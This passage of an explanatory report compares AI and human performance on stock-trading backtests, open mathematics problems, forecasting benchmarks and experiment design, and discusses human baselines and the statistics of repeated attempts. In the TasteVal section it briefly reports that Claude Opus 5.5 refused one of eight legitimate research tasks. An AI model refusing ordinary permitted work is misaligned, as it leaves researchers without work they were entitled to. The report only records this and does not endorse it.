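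The researchers retrained the program each year on past data only, as LeCompte notes in *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* This kept it from learning directly from future prices. But they chose the method and the variables knowing much of what economists had discovered since 1990. An investor in 1990 would have had to guess which methods and variables would work, and would have needed a lot of computing power. Simulated trades also don't move prices, whereas a real fund that buys a rarely traded share pushes up its price.

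Sharpe's argument applies here too. The simulation gave the AI analyst to one fund at a time, while every other investor behaved as before. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, told Walsh that if every investor used the tool, "much of the advantage would go away." So the study measures how much one investor could have gained by being the only one with the AI analyst, and it can't show that AI could make most funds beat the market.

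### When the model already knows what happened

A backtest checks a trading strategy by running it on past prices. Backtesting a language model fairly is harder, because its training data may include what happened next. For example, a model asked to trade in March 2020 has an unfair advantage if its training data covers the pandemic.

Models remember a surprising amount about past share prices. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked three models questions such as what Nvidia's closing price was on March 15, 2022. The models scored 85% on average on price questions, with full marks only for answers within 1%. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.6 Luna guessed, without any market data, whether individual shares had risen or fallen over 20-day periods in 2022. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing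 the more common direction.

Li and colleagues measured how much this memory might raise returns, using five published trading agents that all ran on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The agents traded over six months of 2021, which the training data could have covered, and over the last six months of 2024. The market rose by about 13% to 14% in both periods. The agents' returns were between 50% and 72% lower in the 2024 period, so an agent that had made 40% in 2021 would have made only 11% to 20%. Some of this drop may have come from the agents' designers tuning them to suit earlier markets.

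News can also leak future information into a backtest. If a company announces good results at 4:05 p.m., a backtest that records only the date may let the agent buy at that day's 4:00 p.m. price. Wang tested a simple rule that bought shares after good company news and bet against them after bad news. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when news was sorted by date, but lost 0.07% per trade when it had to wait for the news to come out and trade at the next morning's price.

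Researchers can avoid the memory problem by training models only on text from before the test period, as *DatedGPT* (2026) does with a separate model for each cutoff year. Otherwise, long backtests are misleading and the period after a model's training ends is too short to show much, which *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls a trap.

In Wang's tests, the typical uncertainty (standard error) in a year's alpha was 7.2 percentage points. Beating the market by 2% a year would be excellent for a fund manager. But uncertainty shrinks only with the square root of the number of years, so an agent that truly did this would need about 52 years to show it at the usual standard of evidence.

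### Doing no better than random picks

In the main experiment, Wang tried to remove both kinds of leakage. Six small and mid-size models traded 56 large American companies in three periods: the rising market of January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The models received each headline only after its publication. Wang did 91 runs in total and hid the companies' names and the dates in some of them.

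In 2026, an S&P 500 fund returned 12.1%, while no model averaged more than 8.1% in the runs with hidden names. A simple trend-following rule returned 19.0%, beating every AI agent, as the rule-based baseline did in CEO-Bench.

The models did much better against the S&P 500 fund in 2022 because they kept more than half their money in cash. The fund lost 18.6%, and all six models lost less than that on average. A savings account would also have beaten it. To separate skill from caution, Wang calculated each run's alpha and found that none of the 91 was statistically significant.

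Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a randomly chosen company from the same industry. Runs with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and the models averaged the 54th. The models tended to pick companies with good news, but good news did not predict the next week's returns. The two models that Wang also tested without headlines earned about as much as they did with them. The strongest current models were not tested and might do better.

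### Which results are more than luck

A contest with several entrants will usually have a winner who looks skilled. If each of the six models in Alpha Arena's first season had an even chance of making money, at least one would have made money 98% of the time, and four or more would have lost money about a third of the time. Qwen3 Max's 22% gain is therefore no evidence of skill, especially in a market where prices can move that much in two weeks.

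The models did so badly in the second season that their results are harder to explain by luck. If each attempt had an even chance of making a profit, six or fewer profits in 32 attempts would happen about once in 3,700 seasons. The result was less unlikely than that, because the eight models traded similar shares over the same two weeks and one bad day could hurt them all. The same applies to the agents that did worse than retail traders in August, because nearly all of them ran on one model and most of their trades were bets that prices would rise.

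Small differences between models mean even less. In Wang's tests, two runs of the same model that differed only in a random setting ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart. *LiveOption* (2026), a test of AI agents trading options, found that the typical return was negative in every task. Only one of the gaps it measured remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

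Only the Stanford analyst did so well that luck is not a plausible explanation. It beat most of 3,300 funds over three decades, but this was in a simulation where the methods were chosen afterwards and no rivals used the same program. None of the live results here shows an AI agent beating an index fund by more than luck could explain.

However, published results may miss the best agents. A successful trader has a reason to keep quiet, because rivals who copied the strategy would compete away its profits. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, wrote that when AI trading strategies start working, "you will not hear about it for a while."

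## Solving open problems in mathematics

Successes in mathematics are fairly easy to count because mathematicians get credit for a proof only once others can see it, whereas traders have a reason to hide a strategy that works. Almost no human ever settles an open problem, a question that mathematicians have stated precisely and nobody has answered. In 2026, AI systems settled hundreds of them.

### How often people do it

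The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed problems throughout his career, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website. At the end of 2025, the site listed about 1,100 problems, and people had settled roughly two in five of them.

To estimate a base rate, suppose each solution had two authors and nobody solved more than one problem, which makes 880 people. Roughly 8 billion people have been adults since Erdős began posing problems in the 1930s, so about one adult in nine million has solved one. If 300,000 people earned a doctorate in mathematics in that time, their rate is about 0.3%. These are rough guesses, and Erdős's problems are only a small part of mathematics. But changing the reference class from adults to mathematicians multiplies the rate by more than 25,000, compared with a factor of ten for the change from adults to founders in the invented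 town.

The human rate can also be measured by how long problems stay open. If the average problem on Bloom's list was open for 40 years before somebody solved it or 2025 ended, the problems were open for a combined 44,000 years, and people solved one for every 100 of those years. The rate is similar for a much more famous list, the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million in 2000. By August 2026 people had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture, which is one solution for about 160 years that the problems were open.

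Bloom's list of Erdős problems undercounts human successes. In late 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions that people had already published. Particle.news' *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash* reports Bloom's explanation that "open" on his site meant he didn't know of a solution.

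### 372 problems out of 4,000

Around the same time, Rozhon (2025) gave GPT-5 about 50 open problems and got a few results he considered nontrivial. Larger announcements usually left out the number of attempts. OpenAI published solutions to ten long-standing problems in the summer of 2026, and Willison (2026) pointed out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the company had not said how many others it had tried and failed to solve. A mathematics blog repeated a rumor that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems, which theHigherGeometer (2026) calculated would be a success rate of 2%.

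For its next release, OpenAI did report how many problems the model had attempted. On October 6, 2026, it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of about 4,000 problems attempted, so the model solved or made progress on about 9% of them. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

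The 9% includes partial progress. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of the 372 that the model solved completely at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Each definition of success gives a different rate:

| What counts as success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 tried |
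|---|---|---|
| A solution or some progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 5.9% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 3.9% |

At the human rate of one solution per 100 open problems each year, people would solve about 40 of 4,000 problems in a year and need about six years to match the model's 234 full solutions. But OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems, and they may be easier or harder than Erdős's.

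Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so the model's successes were not limited to obscure questions. Even if the model tried all 500, it solved 18% of them, three times its overall rate of full solutions. Well-known problems may suit a model better because people have published decades of partial results on them.

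OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it. None of the three came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use the language.

### What the AI did and what people did

Erdős conjectured in 1946 that if you mark many points on a flat surface, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 and that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. In June, according to an account that skybrian reposted, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI steered ChatGPT to what was apparently a Lean version of the same result. A mathematician commenting on a post by Marcus, apparently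 about this disproof, thought that it was big news because the problem was famous, but that the solution was about as difficult as earlier AI solutions to less famous Erdős problems.

The Jacobian conjecture says that if a polynomial map passes a certain test from calculus, another polynomial map can always undo it. A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map that passes the test but sends two different inputs to the same output would refute the conjecture. By July 2026, such a map had been found in three dimensions with Anthropic's Fable. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), an explanation for his colleagues, that the example was extremely quick to verify and that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it.

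People had a larger part in proving the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros in question all lie in a vertical strip, and Riemann conjectured that they all lie on its center line.

In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model proved a result about primes related to the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". One of the papers in OpenAI's October release showed that the zeta function has no zeros in the outer eighth of the critical strip on each side. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a sliver along each edge that narrows farther along the strip.

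On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the whole Riemann hypothesis. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, starting from a simpler setting and moving to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. He released about 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. The next day, independent mathematicians ran the code through several proof checkers and confirmed every step.

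Nobody has yet written a readable explanation of the proof. Alpöge's attempt passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

The Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, since hardly anyone could have guided Claude as Alpöge did. The single-prompt results in October are closer to a model's own work, so they call for a different comparison. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing AI, credited any joint solution to the humans until September 2026, when it added a separate "human + AI" label.

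### Why a proof is unlike a company

A correct proof stays correct, whereas a company that passes Fridman's billion-dollar test could fail the next year. A proof can also be checked thoroughly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

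Someone still has to make sure that the computer checked the right theorem. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A careless Lean version that lets a, b and c be zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of that version, but a small slip in another theorem might leave a statement that is true and much easier to prove than the original. Of 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

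Luck matters less in mathematics than in business or trading. It can help someone find a good idea, but the proof still has to be correct. If enough people trade at random, some will get rich, whereas no realistic number of people typing at random would produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One correct proof is good evidence of ability even if the failed attempts weren't reported, but we still need to know about those failures to judge how likely the same person is to solve the next problem.

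Competition also matters less in mathematics. Someone else may publish first, but a better proof does not make another proof wrong. If all mathematicians became more skilled, they would solve more problems, whereas Sharpe's investors would still divide the same returns if they all improved.

Attempts are also quick and usually cheap. The average October result used about three hours' worth of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of this computing at $100 to $1,000. If the failed attempts cost the same, the 4,000 attempts cost between $400,000 and $4 million in total, or about $1,100 to $11,000 for each problem with a result. Failed proofs also don't disturb other people, unlike the thousands of emails that Bottleneck Labs' agents sent to strangers.

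The most famous problems can cost far more to solve. In September 2026 OpenAI solved another Millennium Prize Problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. A reader commenting on Cook's *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimated that the computing for the Lean version alone cost $1 million or $2 million.

### How hard had people tried?

The human rates above are based on numbers of people and years, not attempts. Mathematicians choose problems they think they can solve, and may never have worked seriously on most of the 4,000 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* raises the question of whether mathematicians had worked seriously on the Erdős problems that AI systems had solved by early 2026.

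The number of attempts people made at each problem could greatly change the comparison. If each of the 1,100 problems on Bloom's list had received five serious attempts, people would have succeeded in 440 of 5,500 attempts, or 8%, which is close to the model's 9%. With 50 attempts per problem, the human rate would be 0.8%. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because mathematicians rarely publish their failures. Willison (2026) quotes one of them, Jake Boggan, who had spent thousands of hours over 24 years on Barnette's conjecture, a question about routes along the edges of certain solids. Boggan learned from OpenAI's release that the model had proved it. His own attempts are known only because he wrote an online comment about them.

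It would also be wrong to compare the model's 9% with a human rate of zero on the same 4,000 problems, because the list was limited to problems that people had not solved. First Proof, a mathematics challenge for AI, has the opposite bias. Its organizers used problems that their authors had already solved, so the human success rate was 100% by design. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of the ten problems had been open for years before their authors solved them.

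The objection is weaker for the most famous problems. Mathematicians tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). Navier–Stokes is a more complicated case. A commenter on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) wrote that people had made significant progress on it over two decades, and that OpenAI chose the problem because it had heard they were close to solving it.

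We therefore can't say how much better the October model was than a specialist on a typical problem. But if specialists would often succeed when they tried, then the main reason few adults settle open problems is that few try, and we can infer little from the rarity of success about how hard the problems are, even for people.

How rarely people solve open problems is even weaker evidence of how difficult those problems are for AI. Far more people have run a profitable small business than have settled an Erdős problem, yet all 15 AI-run businesses in Andon Labs' latest test lost money. A person needs years of study, and usually a job that pays for research, before attempting an open problem, whereas a trained model can start on 4,000 of them with a prompt for each.

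## Tests that measured people and AI on the same task

We can only guess how often mathematicians try and fail to solve an open problem. Researchers can measure success rates directly by giving people and AI systems the same task and recording every result, including the bad ones. They have done this in forecasting and in AI research, and in both the best AI systems now do about as well as strong human experts, or better.

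### Forecasting future events

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which people and AI systems estimate the chances of future events. Nobody knows the answers when the test is taken, so a model can't have memorized them, as it might in a test on past events. The test has two kinds of question (Karger, Chen and colleagues, *ForecastBench*, 2024). Market questions come from platforms where people bet on events or publish forecasts. Dataset questions follow a template, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will be at least 10% higher by a certain date.

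Each forecast receives a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Saturday. The score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it rains and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it stays dry.

| Forecast | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Average score if the true chance is 80% |
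|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

The last column shows why forecasters should say what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is 80% will do worse on average by claiming to be certain.

In 2024, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public through Facebook and Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each spent about an hour forecasting 20 questions from a set of 200. The researchers also recruited 39 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, who had nine days and could discuss the questions in the second half of that period. Each group was scored on its median forecast for each question.

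The superforecasters scored 0.096 and the public 0.121, and the public's median forecast beat the superforecasters' on only 22% of the questions. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 after seeing the human crowd's forecasts on the market questions. Without those forecasts, the best model score was 0.136. A forecaster who always gave a 69% chance to the outcome that then happened would score 0.096, and one who always gave it 65% would score about 0.122.

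A year later the public had fallen from second place on the leaderboard to 22nd, while the superforecasters still led, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

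### A human score from 2024

The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts for ForecastBench in 2024. The institute estimates how they would have done on later questions, and acknowledges that this estimate becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the parity claim because it relies on a score that is two years old. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the score's age is a real weakness. *Not So Fast* also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. The claim that they worked alone is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let them discuss the questions for several days.

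Another objection is that a model can do well on market questions by copying the market price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. The scoring can also reward copying. In the 2024 paper, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on open market questions by how close they were to the crowd's latest forecast.

In *The Copier Line*, a writer using the name Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters with the market price to see how much of their accuracy could come from copying it. None beat the price by more than luck could explain, after allowing for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close. The best AI system and the best people may therefore be level on these questions partly because neither can do much better than a price anyone can look up.

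The forecasting platform Metaculus ran a more recent contest with people who were still making forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear about 94% of the time.

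People did better in the individual rankings, where four of the ten professionals outscored every bot and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. The choice of bots also mattered, since a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. Comparisons between people and AI therefore need to specify which AI systems were tested as well as which people.

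In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialized systems. The first conclusion is reasonable if it refers to the best AI systems, though the Metaculus results support "equal" more than "beat".

### Choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well people and AI models choose experiments and learn from the results. They keep the eight tasks secret but published the instructions for a similar one. In that task, the person or AI model picks training text for a small language model from a much larger pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. The better the trained model predicts good-quality text, the higher the score.

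The researchers only described each experiment. A separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, carried it out and reported the result, so fast programmers had no advantage. Jaffe and Sherburn did not tell the agent whether it was working for a person or a model. Every researcher could use up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and had done research related to their task. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt counted as the human score.

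Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this expert baseline, meaning it needed less computing to reach the same score. If the best expert took all 40 hours to reach a score, a model this efficient would take about 17. By the end, however, its improvement over a deliberately weak solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's.

The 2.3 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same figure, 2.25. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the 2.3 indirectly, by comparing Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Opus 5.0, and then converting the result using models that could be compared with both Opus 5.0 and the experts.

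### The best attempt and the typical one

The best attempt on each task is a higher bar than a typical expert's attempt. The best of n people drawn at random from a group will on average be better than n/(n + 1) of the group. With 24 experts and eight tasks, each task had three experts on average, so the best of them would typically beat about 75% of similar experts. Some of that advantage is luck, since an expert who happened to try a good idea early might not do so again.

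The expert baseline also combines the winning results of different people on different tasks, so no single expert matched it. Each model's score on a task, by contrast, was the average of its six attempts. Against a typical expert, Opus 5.5's lead would probably have been larger, and Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the expert baseline, might already have been ahead.

Experts and Opus 5.5 had equal computing, but an expert's attempt cost an average of $9,123, mostly in pay, while an Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282. A laboratory could run Opus 5.5 about 32 times for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best result.

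Jaffe and Sherburn also had another model check 540 of the AI solutions, as well as the experts' solutions, for truly new components. It found none in either group. Without the experts' results, a reader might have concluded that the models were less original than people on the same tasks.

When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Hiding it made the tasks more like ordinary research, where nobody supplies a reliable score after each experiment. No expert attempted this version, so we don't know whether people would have slowed down as much.

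### Choices behind a human baseline

A claim that an AI scored "above the human average" can mean very different things. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a common problem, citing recommendations for human baselines by Wei and colleagues (2025). STREAM is a standard for reporting AI companies' tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but most of its advice on human baselines would apply to any test.

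McCaslin and colleagues want companies to report how many people took part, their qualifications and how the company recruited them. Experts from one laboratory, for example, may share blind spots. Companies should also report how long participants had, what tools they could use and what motivated them to try hard. A company without a human baseline should explain why and offer some other comparison.

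Researchers should report a measure of uncertainty with the scores and state any differences between the human test and the AI test. Wei and colleagues warn, as McCaslin and colleagues report, that researchers often test too few people and sometimes shorten the human version to save money. They recommend calculating the necessary sample size in advance, and the next section explains how.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard and found that they gave many of the details inconsistently. Even published baselines that describe their methods well differ so much that "human" has no standard meaning:

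| Source | People | Conditions | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues | 500 members of the public | One hour | Group median |
| Karger and colleagues | 39 superforecasters | Nine days, with discussion | Group median |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 experts | Up to 40 computing hours, no AI help in choosing experiments | Best attempt at each task |
| *AppSci-Bench* (2026) | Two per task | About four hours, AI assistant allowed | Two separate attempts |
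| *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) | 517 online participants | Five problems each | 80th percentile on each problem |

*AppSci-Bench* tests whether AI models can build other AI agents for business tasks. The human participants could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, so the test compares people who had AI help with AI alone. The AI agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks. A person without an assistant might have done much worse in four hours. AI help might also have improved the results of TasteVal's experts.

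Recruiting a broader group still requires such choices. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of educated adults, but many of them presumably couldn't start a TasteVal task.

Whether an AI beats people on a test can depend on how the people's scores are summarized. Suppose five people score 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90, and an AI scores 60. The AI beats their median of 50 and their average of 56, but scores 30 points below the best person. A company could say that its AI beat people, and a critic could use the same results to say the opposite.

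*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* tests how well people and AI learn the rules of small simulated worlds. The researchers used the 80th percentile on each problem as the human score because some online participants hadn't tried very hard. That concern is sensible, but this choice can set the human score too high. Someone who reached the 80th percentile on every problem would probably finish well above the 80th percentile overall, since most people do better on some problems than on others.

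Using the median forecast of a group has a similar effect. Suppose five forecasters put the chance of an event at 40%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 95%, and it happens. Their median forecast of 70% has a Brier score of 0.09, while their individual scores average 0.13. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier update objected that it compared one model with the median of a crowd. The objection has some merit, though Cassi's system combines several models, so it is somewhat like a crowd too.

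### A matched trial for founders

Researchers could give human founders the same $1,000, accounts, rules and 77 hours as the AI agents in MMM-Bench. The founders and agents would need to start at the same time, because a shop that opens three weeks before Christmas has different customers from one that opens in January.

Like Karger and colleagues, the researchers could recruit two groups. One would be adults who had never run a business, and the other would be founders who had already sold something online. Combining their results would hide the difference between the groups, which might be larger than the difference between people and AI. Even the first group would not represent all adults, because only some people would give up three days for the trial.

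It is hard to design pay that gives founders the right incentives. If they could keep whatever was left of the $1,000, many might spend nothing. If they could keep only their profits, they would lose nothing by gambling the whole amount on advertising. A reasonable compromise would be a fixed wage plus a small bonus for each dollar in the final balance. Founders could still profit from doing nothing, so the researchers would also need to report each business's spending and sales.

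The founders would need to practice with the bank account and website software, but not so much that they could plan a business before the clock started. Jaffe and Sherburn had a similar problem, and gave experts only a general description of their task while the experts read about the field. Founders could practice on an imaginary shop and learn the actual rules when the clock started.

Many founders now use AI for everyday work, so banning it would make the trial less realistic, but allowing it would make it harder to tell what the person contributed. The researchers could randomly assign half of each group to work with an AI assistant and half without. The people with an assistant would show how business is done now, and those without would be the better comparison for an agent working alone.

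In the same 77 hours, a founder who slept for three nights would have about 53 hours for the business, while an agent could work for all 77 and start other agents to help. Founders could perhaps hire helpers too, if they paid them from the $1,000. At the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn used for experts' pay, 53 hours of a founder's time would cost about $6,300, more than six times the starting money. The researchers should therefore publish profits both before and after subtracting the cost of the founder's time or the model's computing.

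Customers should not be able to tell whether a person or an AI agent runs a shop, because their opinions of AI might affect sales. If the researchers thought it wrong to conceal this, they could post the same notice on every site saying that either might be running it.

The results should include the share of businesses that sold anything, the share that made a profit, the median profit and every individual result. Comparing only the best founder with the best agent would favor the larger group. By the same formula as before, the best of 50 founders would on average beat 98% of similar founders, while the best of five agent attempts would beat only 83% of similar attempts.

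### What the trial would miss

Outside the trial, founders may have more than $1,000 and a website, such as a former employer who needs a supplier or a cousin who will buy the first order. MMM-Bench's ban on contacting strangers would leave these relationships available to people but not to agents. Banning sales to friends and relatives as well would make the trial fairer, but the human result would then understate how well people do in ordinary life, where many founders can rely on these relationships.

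The trial would also supply the legal identity that an AI agent lacks. A person can open a bank account, sign a lease, borrow money and be sued, whereas the agents in MMM-Bench received their accounts from Andon Labs. If everyone received ready-made accounts, the trial would show who was better at choosing a product and finding customers, but not whether an agent could start a business without a person or company taking legal responsibility for it.

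A trial that began now would have to follow the agents' businesses until the end of 2031 before it could compare their survival with the five-year rate for new workplaces. The researchers would also have to decide whether to replace the original model when better ones came out. If they kept it, its businesses might have to compete with others run by newer models, but replacing it would mean that the five-year result no longer measured a single model.

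## How many attempts a fair comparison needs

The matched trial for founders would need far more than 15 businesses on each side if it measured a rare outcome. With a few short formulas, we can calculate how many it would need and judge how much evidence a single success or a run of failures provides. In each formula, p is the success rate per attempt and n is the number of attempts.

### At least one success

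An attempt that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If n such attempts are independent, meaning the result of one doesn't change the chances of another, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose an AI agent builds a successful company once in 1,000 attempts on average, and a laboratory runs 1,000 attempts. The chance of at least one success is 63% (1 − 0.999^1,000), not 100%, because some laboratories would get two or three successes and others none.

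| Attempts, each with a 0.1% chance | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 3,000 | 95% |

A person with the same 0.1% chance might start two or three companies in a lifetime and would almost certainly fail every time. As in the invented town, only the number of attempts differs. By the same formula, if 3,000 unskilled funds each have even odds of beating the index in any given year, there is a 95% chance that at least one will beat it ten years in a row.

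### Copies that fail together

A thousand copies of one AI model may not make a thousand independent attempts. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) gives the example of a model that always gets half the questions right and always gets the other half wrong. Its average success rate is 50%, so if attempts were independent, two tries would be enough for 75% of the questions. The actual figure stays at 50%, because the model fails the same questions on the second try.

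Something similar could happen with companies. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent's success rate at building a company is one in 100, and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average rate is still one in 1,000, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is about 10% instead of 63%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that when attempts share a hidden success rate in this way, the formula gives an upper limit on the chance of at least one success.

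Copies can also interfere with one another. If 1,000 agents all decide to sell visits from Santa, they will compete for the same parents. In MMM-Bench, models from different companies chose similar seasons for their businesses, if not similar products. Claude Fable 5.2 opened Santa Picked Up, and GPT-6.2 Astra opened Jolly Take, according to Andon Labs.

Statisticians measure this kind of dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if attempts are independent and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. For estimating a success rate, n correlated attempts are worth only n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand attempts are worth about ten. (This number tells us how precisely we know the rate, and can't simply replace n in the formula for at least one success.)

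Measured correlations are often much higher than 0.1. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model forecast about as well as 1.4 independent forecasters. Mixing models from different companies may not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. However, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that two models can agree just because some questions are easy and others are hard. People would also agree more on the easy questions.

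Bay and Yearick separated these two effects for a small Llama model that made 256 attempts at each of 500 math problems in each of five sessions. After adjusting for each problem's difficulty, they found a correlation of only 0.0007 between attempts in the same session. The formula therefore works well for repeated tries at one math problem whose p is known, but not for an average p across easy and hard problems. Nobody has measured this for AI-run companies, where the agents also share a market.

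### What a row of failures rules out

MMM-Bench recorded no profits in 15 attempts, but the agents' true success rate could still be well above zero. The usual upper bound is the success rate p at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 18% for 15 failures. Success rates below this one-sided 95% upper bound remain compatible with the result.

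Each of the three models ran only five of the businesses, and zero successes in five attempts is consistent with a success rate as high as 45%. Both bounds assume that attempts are independent, and they would be higher if the agents tended to fail together.

For larger samples, the rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3 ÷ n. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial has suffered. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients. After 100 failures it gives 3%, which is almost exactly right, but after 15 it gives 20% instead of 18%.

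The standard error, a more familiar measure of uncertainty, doesn't help here. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that its estimate can be zero when every attempt fails, which looks like certainty even after only five attempts.

How strongly the agents' 0 of 15 suggests that they are worse than people depends on how often people succeed under the same rules, which nobody has measured. If 5% of human founders made a profit in 77 hours, there would be a 46% chance that none in a group of 15 did (0.95^15). If 25% made a profit, that chance would be only 1.3%, and the agents' result would be good evidence that they were worse.

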